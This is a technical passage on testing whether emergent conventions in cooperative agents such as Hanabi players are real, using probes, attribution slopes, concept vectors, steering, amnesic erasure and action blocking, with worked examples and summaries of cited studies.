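In Pong and Collectors, a message could directly affect only the receiver's next output. Recurrent agents can act on a hint several turns later, so a filter that looks only at the next action would discard the step where the hint arrived. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need to account for effects on hidden states over time.

To adapt the method, the analyst can measure the change in action probabilities at each of the next few steps and keep the message if any change exceeds the threshold. The analyst then trains probes on the hidden states between the message and the response. The analyst should fix the number of steps in advance, because a longer window gives every message more chances to pass.

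The change a message makes to an agent's hidden state may not matter to the task, so selecting steps by that change can mislead, even if it seems easier. In *Early to Share, Late to Save*, Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam (2026) trained two recurrent agents to follow written directions through buildings, with a limit on how many messages they could send. With a limit of three, the agents sent most of their messages in the first three steps. The messages made the agents' hidden states more alike, and the states kept growing more alike after the messages had mostly stopped. Yet in unfamiliar buildings the main agent reached its goal 8.9 per cent of the time with messages and 8.7 per cent without. A filter on hidden states would have selected many steps at which communication made almost no difference to success.

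A hint can also have delayed effects through the game itself, because it changes the partner's next move and therefore the stacks and later play. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives a method for separating the part of a later effect that passes through other agents' responses from the part that passes through the environment. In one example, a planner tells another agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The whole effect passes through the other agent's response, because the planner can't move anything itself. When the researchers change the second agent's pickup directly, the total effect is the same, but some of it now passes through the environment. For a Hanabi hint, this separation could help the analyst keep steps where the partner responded to the hint and leave out those where only the position had changed.

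Some messages take several steps to send. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) studied recurrent agents that had to meet at an item and pick it up together, sending one of four symbols at each step. The researchers joined all of an agent's symbols from an episode into a chain and trained linear probes on the chains. The probes did better than chance at predicting the items' positions and scores and, in a second game, when the items had appeared. The researchers did not test which symbols the receivers used. To find out, an analyst would need to replace the symbols both separately and together, as with duplicate copies of a hint.

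## Testing whether the action depends on what the probe reads

Suppose occlusion shows that a red hint makes the receiver play its second card, and a probe can then predict from the receiver's hidden state whether that card is playable. The hint could still affect the action through one part of the network and the probe's output through another, so the analyst needs to test directly whether the action depends on what the probe reads.

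### Two attributions and a slope

Let x be the receiver's input, h its hidden state, and z the logit of the action that the convention prompts (or, better, the gap between that logit and an alternative's). The probe's output, before it becomes a probability, is p = w · h + b. Let x̃ be the same input with the signal replaced by another legal one. The analyst measures

A_z = z(x) − z(x̃)

A_p = p(x) − p(x̃)

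D = ∇ₕz · w / ‖w‖

A_z is the attribution of the action to the signal, and A_p is the attribution of the probe's output to the signal. The same methods, including integrated gradients, work for both because the probe's output is also a number that depends on the input. D is how fast z rises as the hidden state moves in the direction of w, the probe's weight vector. Dividing by ‖w‖, the length of w, keeps larger weights from increasing D.

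A_p is useful on its own because a value close to zero means the probe relies on something other than the hint, such as the height of the stacks. In that case, the probe's accuracy is little evidence about the convention.

D can be small even if A_z and A_p are both large. Let c be the change that the signal makes to the hidden state h. If z is linear in h, then A_z = ∇ₕz · c and A_p = w · c. So A_z measures how much c overlaps with ∇ₕz, the direction that drives the action, and A_p measures how much c overlaps with w, the probe's direction. Neither measures how much ∇ₕz and w overlap with each other, and c can overlap with both even if they are perpendicular.

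### A receiver with three units

Suppose a receiver's hidden state has only three numbers. The signal s is 1 after a red hint and 0 otherwise, and g, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the literal evidence that the second card is playable. The hidden state is

h = (s, g, s)

so it stores the hint twice. The receiver plays the card with probability σ(z), where

z = 4h₁ + 2h₂ − 3

and the analyst's probe has weights w = (1, 0, 3) and b = 0. The table takes g = 0.5 and starts each change to the hidden state from the state after a red hint.

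| Situation | Probe output p | Action logit z | Chance of playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No red hint | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Red hint | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Red hint, h₁ set to zero | 3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Red hint, h₂ set to zero | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Red hint, h₃ set to zero | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Red hint, direction w removed | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The hint raises both z and p by 4, so both attributions are large. But three-quarters of the probe's output comes from h₃, which doesn't affect the action. Setting h₃ to zero lowers p from 4 to 1 and leaves z unchanged. Setting h₁ to zero removes the hint's effect on the action but lowers p only to 3.

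The last row removes the whole of the probe's direction by projection, which subtracts from h the part that lies along w:

h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w = (1, 0.5, 1) − 0.4 × (1, 0, 3) = (0.6, 0.5, −0.2)

The probe now gives 0, as it would with no hint, but z falls only to 0.4 and the receiver still plays the card more often than not. The gradient of z is (4, 2, 0), so D is 4/√10, or about 1.26, compared with 4.47 in the steepest direction. The ratio of these slopes, 0.28, is the cosine of the angle between w and the gradient. A cosine of 1 would mean that the probe and the action depend on the components of the hidden state in the same proportions.

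The slope also explains the drop. The hint moves the hidden state about 1.26 units along w, and z rises by about 1.26 per unit. This movement therefore contributes 1.6 of the 4 points that the hint adds to z, which is exactly the amount lost when w is removed.

### Different probes with the same output

A small slope doesn't show that the receiver ignores the content. A probe with weights (4, 0, 0) gives the same output as the original throughout play, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal. But its slope is 4 instead of 1.26, and removing its direction returns z to −2. The analyst can't use recorded games to choose between these probes, so the conclusion about whether the action depends on the hint could depend on how training happened to divide the weight between h₁ and h₃.

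Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, describe something similar in a language model. They trained a logistic probe to tell true statements from false ones, varying the penalty on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent, but only about 4 of the 30 network features that mattered most to the probe under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 under no penalty. They therefore left this probe out of their main experiments and used a direction calculated from a formula that has no penalty to choose.

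This could also explain why pushing the gridworld agent's memory along a probe's direction barely changed its behaviour. The agent may have used another copy of the information, which had little weight in the probe.

### Concept activation vectors

Measuring a slope along a learned direction goes back to work on image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know whether a network's output depends on a concept that a person would recognise, such as whether stripes matter when it labels a picture "zebra". Their method, called TCAV, has five steps:

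1. Collect examples of the concept, such as pictures of striped things, and a set of random examples.
2. Record the activity of one layer of the network on both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart.
3. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, which points towards the concept. They call this a concept activation vector.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate the slope of the "zebra" logit along that vector.
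5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the slope is positive.

The vector w comes from a linear probe's weights, and D is the slope of the action's logit along w. For the red hint, the concept examples would be hidden states from moments when the second card is playable. The score would be the share of red-hint moments at which the logit for playing that card rises along w.

A classifier trained on any two sets of pictures produces a vector, even if the sets have nothing to do with a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random examples, and accept a concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. An analyst of cooperative agents could do the same and also compare the slope with the slopes for probes trained on shuffled labels.

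The score counts only the sign of the slope. In the three-unit receiver, the slope along w is 1.26 in every state, so the score would be a perfect 1 even though most of the probe's output comes from a unit that doesn't affect the action. A measure for conventions should probably also take the size of the slope into account, an option that Kim and colleagues mention.

They also describe a relative version that trains the classifier to separate one concept from another, such as dotted from striped. This would suit rival labels such as "playable" and "a 1". The classifier would give a direction from "a 1" to "playable", and z should rise along it if playability is what matters to the receiver.

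### Weights and patterns

A probe does not always give weight to the parts of the network that hold a concept, so we can't assume that w is the concept's direction. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows this for linear models in general. The paper is about brain recordings, where researchers often treated a classifier's large weights as a map of the regions involved in a task.

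In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best way to recover the signal is to subtract x₂ from x₁, which gives them equally large weights (1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂) even though x₂ contains no signal. In another example, the best classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one. The informative sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label, and the uninformative sensor alone has a correlation of 0.04, but the weighted combination reaches 0.92 because the uninformative sensor helps cancel noise.

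Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the strengths with which the signal appears in each sensor a pattern. For a single linear probe, the pattern a follows from the filter:

a ∝ Σₕ w = Cov(h, p)

Σₕ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how the units vary together. In practice, the analyst calculates how strongly each unit varies with the probe's output. For the two sensors, if signal and disturbance are independent, this gives (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in x₁.

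Treating a filter as a pattern can make the slope D misleading in either direction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two units in a Hanabi agent, s is the meaning of a hint, and d is the height of the stacks. The agent's action depends only on the stacks, with z = −4x₂. The slope along the probe's weights is 4/√2, or about 2.8, so the action seems to depend on the hint's meaning when it doesn't. The slope along the pattern is correctly zero. A_z would also expose the mistake, because replacing the hint doesn't change x₂ or the action.

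In the three-unit receiver, by contrast, the filter understates the dependence. If literal evidence is independent of the hint, the pattern is (1, 0, 1), and its cosine with the gradient of z is 0.63, compared with 0.28 for the filter. Moving the hidden state by (1, 0, 1) has the same effect as a red hint, raising z from −2 to 2. Moving it along the filter w until the probe's output has risen by the same 4 points raises z only to −0.4, which gives a 40 per cent chance of playing.

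Noise could explain the uneven weights. Suppose h₁ and h₃ carry the hint equally strongly, but the noise in h₁ has three times the variance of the noise in h₃. The best linear classifier then weights h₃ three times as heavily because it is less noisy, but the receiver may still act on h₁.

### Checking patterns against a known direction

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the distinction on image networks using pairs of pictures that differed only in one added feature. In one dataset, they added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures, which encouraged the network to use it as a shortcut. The change in a layer's activity between the pictures in a pair shows the feature's actual direction.

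They compared this direction with a classifier's weights and with the pattern, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference between the two groups' average activity. The pattern was closer to the actual direction in all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets with artificial features. The weights were better at separating pictures with and without the feature, as expected, since the classifier was trained to do that. Rescaling each unit's activity brought the weights closer to the actual direction, but the pattern was still closer.

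An analyst can make similar pairs for Hanabi by replacing a red hint with a blue one, then take the difference in hidden state to get c. This is a useful check on the pattern, but c includes the hint's colour and literal information as well as any conventional meaning, so it is too broad to be the direction of "playable".

Patterns have a related weakness, because they include whatever tends to accompany the concept. Suppose that in the recorded games the literal evidence about the second card is stronger when the hint is red, so that g is higher by 0.5 on average. The pattern for the three-unit receiver becomes (1, 0.5, 1), and moving the hidden state by that amount raises z by 5 instead of 4. The extra point comes from literal evidence, which the analyst is trying to separate from the convention. Calculating the pattern only from moments with matching literal information helps, for example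 by using a sample in which the second card always has even odds of being playable.

### Directions that predict and directions that steer

Language models provide more recent evidence on whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best one for changing behaviour. Researchers often "steer" these models by adding a direction to the hidden state. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared a whole range of directions between a filter and a pattern:

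w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, Σ_W is the within-group covariance, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction makes full use of the covariance to cancel noise, as a filter does. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ, which is the pattern.

A stronger push has larger effects in general, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best directions for steering lay closer to Δμ than the best directions for probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, a direction partway along the range steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than Δμ, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and the steering test used matched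 texts.

The equal-disturbance rule would carry over well to cooperative agents. An analyst could choose a strength for each direction so that all of them change the agent's policy equally when there has been no recent hint, then see which direction does most to prompt the response after a hint. Without such a rule, a direction may appear to control a convention only because it disrupts play in general.

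Sadeghi and Becker also carried directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, though nine pairs were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. If the same were true of agents from different training runs, a probe that transferred well between them would be weak evidence that both act on the content in the same way.

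Driving a probe to an extreme output is not enough to change behaviour either. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes steering a model strongly enough to push a probe's probability to about 0.9999. By the probe's own measure, this almost always worked. The median steering strength was between about 4 and 12, but some cases needed up to 249. Because success by this measure doesn't guarantee good output, the researchers also had a language model judge the steered models' text.

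A direction that both predicts and steers may still represent something other than the analyst's label. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied directions that supposedly represent concepts such as correctness in question answering. They found that probing and steering instead followed how the possible answers ranked by a property they call basin mass. The direction seemed to work when this ranking agreed with the concept, but its effects reversed when the two conflicted. Even probes trained only on the ranking of wrong answers could identify correct ones.

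Something similar could easily happen with a probe for "playable", because good agents usually play playable cards. The probe may pick up the receiver's inclination to play the card, and then z would rise steeply along w almost by definition. To separate playability from this inclination, the analyst could test the probe when the card is playable but the receiver prefers another move, such as hinting at a more urgent card.

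### When the action comes several turns later

For a recurrent agent, the hint, the probed hidden state and the action may belong to different turns. Suppose the hint arrives at turn t, the analyst probes the hidden state at turn k, and the action comes at turn n. A_p is then the change in the probe's output at turn k when the analyst replaces the hint at turn t and runs the network forward. A_z is the change in the action's logit at turn n. The slope has to pass through every turn in between:

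D(k, n) = ∇z_n · J_n J_(n−1) ⋯ J_(k+1) · w / ‖w‖

∇z_n is the gradient of the action's logit with respect to the hidden state at turn n. Each J is a matrix of gradients of one turn's hidden state with respect to the previous turn's, with the observations held fixed. Standard software can carry the gradient of z_n back to the hidden state at turn k in a single pass, without writing out these matrices.

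The slope for the next action can be small while the slope for a later one is large. Suppose that between turns the three-unit receiver copies h₃ into h₁ and leaves h₂ unchanged. The gradient of the next turn's z with respect to the present hidden state is then (0, 2, 4). Its cosine with the probe's weights is 0.85, compared with 0.28 for the present turn's action. The receiver therefore stores the hint for later in h₃, which seemed useless when only the present action was considered. To detect such delayed effects, an analyst should calculate the slope for each of the next few actions, up to a limit fixed in advance.

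The hidden state must also include everything the network carries forward. The LSTM, a common recurrent design, passes on two sets of numbers, and a slope calculated through only one of them misses any influence that passes through the other. The same information can also move between units from turn to turn, so a probe trained just after the hint may fail two turns later even though the agent still holds the information. Training a separate probe for each delay avoids mistaking this for forgetting.

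Giving a single probe the hidden states from several turns brings back the problem with weights. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that sees brain activity from before and after a stimulus. Because the difference between the two is highly informative, the classifier may put a large weight on the earlier activity, which can't contain information about the stimulus. A probe given hidden states from before and after a red hint could do the same, and an analyst who read its weights as a timeline would wrongly conclude that the convention's content was present before the hint.

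D is also a local measure, so saturation can make it misleadingly small, as it can with gradient saliency. Measuring the slope at several points between the states with and without the hint is less prone to this error, as is removing or adding the direction. D measures only the effect that passes through memory, because the calculation keeps later observations fixed.

### Tracing a probe's output back to earlier words

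Some recent methods break A_p down further to show where in the input or the network a probe's output comes from. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) does this for probes that classify the relation between two things in a sentence, such as a bridge that crosses a river. The probe uses the model's activity just before it writes the name of the second thing, so the evidence has to come from earlier words. This is roughly like an agent acting on an earlier hint.

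In these models, components called attention heads bring information forward from earlier words. What a head adds at a given point is a sum of contributions, one from each earlier word. The probe takes a weighted sum of what the heads add, so its output splits exactly into a part for each word:

TokenScore(j) = Σ_m ΔW_m · x_m(j)

Here x_m(j) is the part of the probe's m-th input that comes from word j, and ΔW_m is that input's weight in favour of the predicted relation over its rivals. Summing by head instead of by word gives a HeadScore.

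For the sentence about the bridge, the word "crosses" scored highly, but so did "bridge", which tends to occur with the relation but doesn't state it. Popovič and Färber checked how often such cues could explain the probe's errors. Across four models, the scores closely followed words typical of the wrongly predicted relation in only 5.3 to 7.7 per cent of errors. Popovič and Färber stress that the scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's own computation.

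For a Hanabi agent built on attention, such scores could show whether a probe for "playable" relies on the red hint or on a discard two turns later. Recurrent networks don't allow the same exact split because each turn's update mixes new information with old, so the analyst would have to replace each past move separately and measure the change in p.

### Tracing circuits for the probe and for the output

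Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced probes' outputs back through the network. They replaced parts of two small language models with approximations made of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, so they could follow which features contributed to a chosen output. Researchers normally use this method to explain the model's next word. Palit and colleagues ran it once for the next word and once for a probe's output, compared the two sets of features, and removed the ones that appeared in only one set.

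The table gives their results for two probes on the larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The starting scores were 102.5 for toxicity and 41.9 for truthfulness.

| Features removed | Toxicity: change in probe score | Toxicity: next word changed | Truthfulness: change in probe score | Truthfulness: next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's set | −61.2 | 0% | −12.0 | 25% |
| Only in the next word's set | −0.7 | 100% | 0.0 | 100% |
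| In both sets | −66.0 | 38% | −38.9 | 67% |

The toxicity result matches the one in the three-unit receiver, where removing h₃ lowers the probe's output but does not change the action. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, where the features common to both sets matter most. The separation also partly failed on the smaller model, because removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe hardly changed the probe's score.

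Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing and saying depend on separate circuits, which seems too general. In one of their examples, the text quotes a toxic remark from a harassment report, and the model continues with the word "removed". There is little reason for that word to depend on how toxic the remark was, so finding separate circuits is not very surprising. A convention predicts that a specific action depends on specific content, so the choice of which output to trace matters much more. If the analyst traced the receiver's preference for an unrelated move, separate circuits would not be evidence against the convention.

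### Features that the probe and the behaviour share

Tiwari and colleagues chose an output that should depend on the concept their probe detects. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively, gave it factual statements, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe scored 0.98 at separating true statements from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

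They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of mostly inactive features, to divide one layer's activity into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each. The top 16 features in the two rankings had only 2 in common, though that is far more than the 0.02 expected by chance.

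Going further down both rankings gave larger groups of shared features. Removing 16 shared features changed the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27 per cent. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent of answers, and removing as many random features changed 1 per cent. The probe-only features had more effect on the probe's own output, changing it by 24 per cent compared with 5 per cent for the shared features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't due to a general breakdown.

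Further tests, averaged over five seeds, complicate the result. Each row removes 16 features, apart from the last, which removes the probe's whole direction.

| Removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output, counting how active they are | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Features in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Features closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 16.4% |
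| Features with the steepest effect on the answer | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | – |

The gradient ranking by itself did no better than the probe ranking, so a large gradient does not reliably predict the effect of removing a feature. Tiwari and colleagues point out that a feature can have a large gradient but rarely be active, in which case removing it does nothing. The probe's direction as a whole did affect behaviour, and so did the features that contributed most to its output in practice, but the weights alone did not show which features mattered.

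The advantage of the shared features also narrowed when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for the probe's own features. In one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 altered answers went from "True" to "False". These results show that the features affect the answer, but not that they represent truth.

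The experiment covered one language model, one layer and one autoencoder. It did not involve cooperative agents, and the model had no partner with which to form a convention. The procedure would be simpler on many cooperative agents, because a hidden state of a few hundred numbers is small enough to examine without an autoencoder.

If the hint changes unit i by c_i, an analyst could rank the units by w_i c_i, each unit's contribution to the change in the probe's output, and separately by (∂z/∂h_i) c_i, its approximate contribution to the change in the action. Multiplying by c_i removes units that the hint does not change, even if the action is sensitive to them. In the three-unit receiver, the contributions to the probe are 1, 0 and 3, and the contributions to the action are 4, 0 and 0. Only h₁ contributes to both, and h₂, which holds the literal evidence, contributes to neither.

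## Intervening on signals, representations and actions

Slopes and rankings of units only estimate what would happen if the hidden state changed. To find out what does happen, the analyst has to change something and let the agents play on. The change can be to the signal, to the hidden state that should hold the signal's meaning, or to the action that the meaning should prompt. For the invented rule that a red hint means "play your second card", the predictions are:

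| Intervention | Result if the rule is real | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace another hint with a red one and leave the cards alone | The receiver plays its second card more often, even when the card is unplayable | The action stays the same, or any change of hint has the same effect |
| Shift the hidden state towards "second card playable", or erase that content | Shifting prompts the play without a red hint, erasing prevents it after one, and other play stays much the same | Random changes of the same size do as much |
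| Forbid the receiver to play its second card straight after a red hint | The team loses more than it does from equally frequent random blocks | The team loses no more than it does from random blocks |

Swapping the signal can show that the hint causes the action, but not what the receiver takes the hint to mean. Changing the receiver's hidden state tests whether the action depends on that meaning, and blocking the action measures how much it helps the team.

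### Swapping the signal

In recorded play, red hints tend to come with other cues that a card is playable, such as low stacks. Swapping the hint breaks this link. If the analyst inserts a red hint when the second card is useless, and the receiver plays that card and loses a life, the hint very probably caused the play.

Changing the hint also changes the literal information. To control for this, the analyst can calculate the probability that a literal observer would assign to the second card being playable under each hint, and keep only the pairs where the two probabilities are nearly equal.

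Without an intervention, agents that ignore each other can appear to coordinate. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses recorded play from a game in which three pursuers chase an evader to estimate how much each pursuer's moves influence its teammates' next moves. Some of the pursuers were simple programs that ran straight at the evader and ignored their teammates. Their measured influence still rose slightly when the evader was much faster than they were, which the paper calls "phantom coordination". This was probably because all three were reacting to the same evader. If the analyst changed one pursuer's position in another's input and left the evader where it was, these programs would not change course.

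Some pursuers in the same game developed what looks like a convention without a signal. They were trained without being able to see one another, and each learned to catch the evader from its own fixed angle. Another training run could presumably have assigned the angles differently. A swap could not detect this kind of convention because there is no signal to replace, so a negative result is evidence against a particular rule about a signal, not against conventions in general. To test for fixed roles, the analyst could team up pursuers from different runs that had learned the same angle.

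Replacing the whole partner is a cruder swap. When level-5 agents played a card immediately after a colour hint, the play failed far more often with a level-1 partner than with their usual one. Fukushima and Puphal found a smaller rise at level 2, to 4.6 per cent. The agents seem to keep following the colour rule when the hints no longer support it. This is weaker evidence than a change to the hint alone, because a new partner also plays and discards differently.

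### Steering a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) gives the best demonstration of steering in a recurrent game-playing agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Its memory has the same layout as the grid, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers.

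The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from a square's 32 numbers, how the agent would next step onto that square: from above, below, left or right, or never. Other probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Each possible answer k has its own weight vector w_k, and the researchers steered the agent by adding that vector to the square's memory g:

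g′ = g + αw_k

The strength α was 1 in the main experiments.

They then built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent stepped there. In a second set of levels, they did the same for the route the agent pushed a box along. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

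| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did much better in every row, so the agent's behaviour depends on what the probes decode. This result is far clearer than the gridworld experiment's. Requiring the agent to finish the level also helps rule out mere confusion, because a confused agent would often fail.

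The random vectors still succeeded in roughly 30 per cent of trials in most rows. With only two routes, any vector that steers the agent away from the short one may send it down the long one. A random vector is less likely to produce the predicted action in Hanabi, which offers up to 20 actions. Success also varied widely between the five sets of random vectors, with a standard deviation of up to 37.9 percentage points, so an analyst who tried only one random vector could easily get a misleading comparison.

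Steering worked less well without the "never" vectors, especially for the agent's own route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its path largely by avoiding certain squares. A Hanabi receiver might similarly store a convention as a reason against other moves. An analyst who steered only towards "playable" could miss this.

The experiment had only one agent, so it could not involve a convention. It also repeated its edits over many steps, whereas a hint arrives once. To test whether a receiver remembers a hint's meaning, the analyst should change the hidden state once, on the turn of the hint, and see whether the effect lasts until the receiver acts. Bush and colleagues combined probes with interventions but left out attribution, the other half of the method, because they argued that it can depend on subjective interpretation.

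### Erasing what a probe can find

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced for language models, tests whether a network needs a property by removing it:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses, by projection.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and repeat, until no classifier does meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label.
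4. Run the rest of the network on the erased hidden states and compare its output with the original.

The repetition matters because a network can hold the same information in several places. The three-unit receiver still played the card more often than not after the probe's direction was removed once. A second round would remove the rest of the hint and return the action's logit to −2, its value with no hint.

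Elazar and colleagues use two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, to measure the damage from removing any directions. The other restores the correct labels for the removed property and retrains the later part of the network. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

They applied the method to BERT's ability to predict words visible in its input. BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent before any erasure.

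| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
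| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but erasing this information did not hurt performance on the task. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much a property mattered to the task. The first row shows why the random control is necessary. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage, so most of the damage can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information.

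The result also depended on the task. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random removal lowered it to 57.3. This small effect suggests that a network may use information only when the task is hard enough to require it. A Hanabi receiver that has already identified its second card doesn't need a red hint to play it. The analyst should therefore erase "playable" at moments when the literal information leaves the question open.

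If erasure has no effect, the receiver may still be using the content. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later parts of a network can sometimes reconstruct what is missing. When Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, again with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points of accuracy. A recurrent agent has more chances to recover the content because it receives new observations every turn. Training a fresh probe at the turn when the receiver acts would test whether the content is still gone.

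### Hidden states that never occur in play

Steering and erasure can both produce hidden states that the network never encountered in training, and training did not ensure that it responds sensibly to them. If the receiver stops playing its second card, the edit may have removed the hint's meaning or broken the network. A receiver that does use the content may also fail to respond because the edit disrupted too much else, which could lead us to conclude wrongly that it ignores the content.

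When Bush and colleagues varied the steering strength α, steering worked less well if α was too low or too high. Editing more squares along the long route helped at low α but hurt at high α. They attribute the failures at high α to activity moving outside its normal range. An analyst who tried only one strength could therefore conclude that a real representation had no effect, so it is better to report results over a range of strengths.

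A small push can be unnatural too. Two units of the three-unit receiver are always equal in play, but a push along the probe's weights makes them differ. One partial remedy is to take the new value from another recorded game. If h is the receiver's hidden state and h* is a state from a different moment, the analyst can use

h′ = h + [(w · h* − w · h) / ‖w‖²] w

This gives the probe the output it had at the other moment and leaves the part of the state orthogonal to w unchanged. The probe's output stays within its normal range, but the new state can still be contradictory, for example by combining "second card playable" with a memory of hints that ruled this out. Choosing moments with similar literal information reduces this risk.

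The analyst should also check behaviour unrelated to the convention, such as whether the receiver still plays fully identified cards. In a recurrent agent, this check has to include later turns because the network carries any damage forward.

### Blocking the response to a colour hint

Blocking an action avoids editing the hidden state. Fukushima and Puphal let a Hanabi agent's network choose a move as usual. If it chose the kind of play they wanted to block, they substituted its next-best move. They used the same 1,000 decks in every condition, so differences in the cards dealt did not affect the comparison.

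"Connecting attribution and probing to identify emergent conventions in cooperative agents" first stopped both level-5 players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint on it. The average score fell by 2.03 points, from 24.10 to 22.07. Blocking only one player lowered the score by 0.92 points. The blocked player's convention gap fell from 22.0 to 15.5 percentage points, while the partner's hardly changed. At level 2, where the colour rule is weaker, blocking both players lowered the score by 1.21 points.

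Players made many of the blocked plays on their next turn instead. Plays of cards known only by colour, made after a delay of one turn, rose from 1.5 to 16.7 per cent of all plays. The gap for these plays was still 53 percentage points, so the agent evidently still followed the rule after the delay, but this doesn't show that its memory stored the meaning. If the agent's input includes the running record of hints, the agent can see on the next turn that it knows only the card's colour and apply the rule then.

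To close this route as well, Fukushima and Puphal forbade the agents to play any card known only through colour hints. This lowered the agents' score by 5.77 points and reduced the total gap to 3.5 percentage points. A larger share of the agents' plays used fully identified cards, and 40 per cent of the moves that replaced the forbidden plays were discards.

### Comparing with random blocks

Blocking any frequent move disturbs a game, even if the move isn't part of a convention. Fukushima and Puphal therefore also blocked plays at random, matching the average number blocked per game in the condition they were checking. The difference in harm to play between that condition and random blocking is the part specific to the chosen plays.

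They applied this control to the eight categories of play that contributed most to the gap. The largest category, a group of plays on colour-hinted cards, made up 12.6 per cent of plays and had a gap of 57 percentage points. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, while random blocks of equal frequency lowered it by 0.27. The remaining 0.12 points would be the convention's contribution, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference includes zero. Blocking any of the other seven categories did not clearly lower the score more than random blocking either. For one of them, blocking seemed to do less harm than random blocking, but a repeat on new decks gave a smaller difference and was inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

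Blocking all eight categories together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately add up to only 0.77. Fukushima and Puphal's explanation is that agents that lose one way of using a hint can switch to another, so a single block has little effect, whereas a joint block removes several ways at once. Even under the joint block, delayed plays of cards known only by colour rose to 16.3 per cent of plays, so the agents still had some alternatives.

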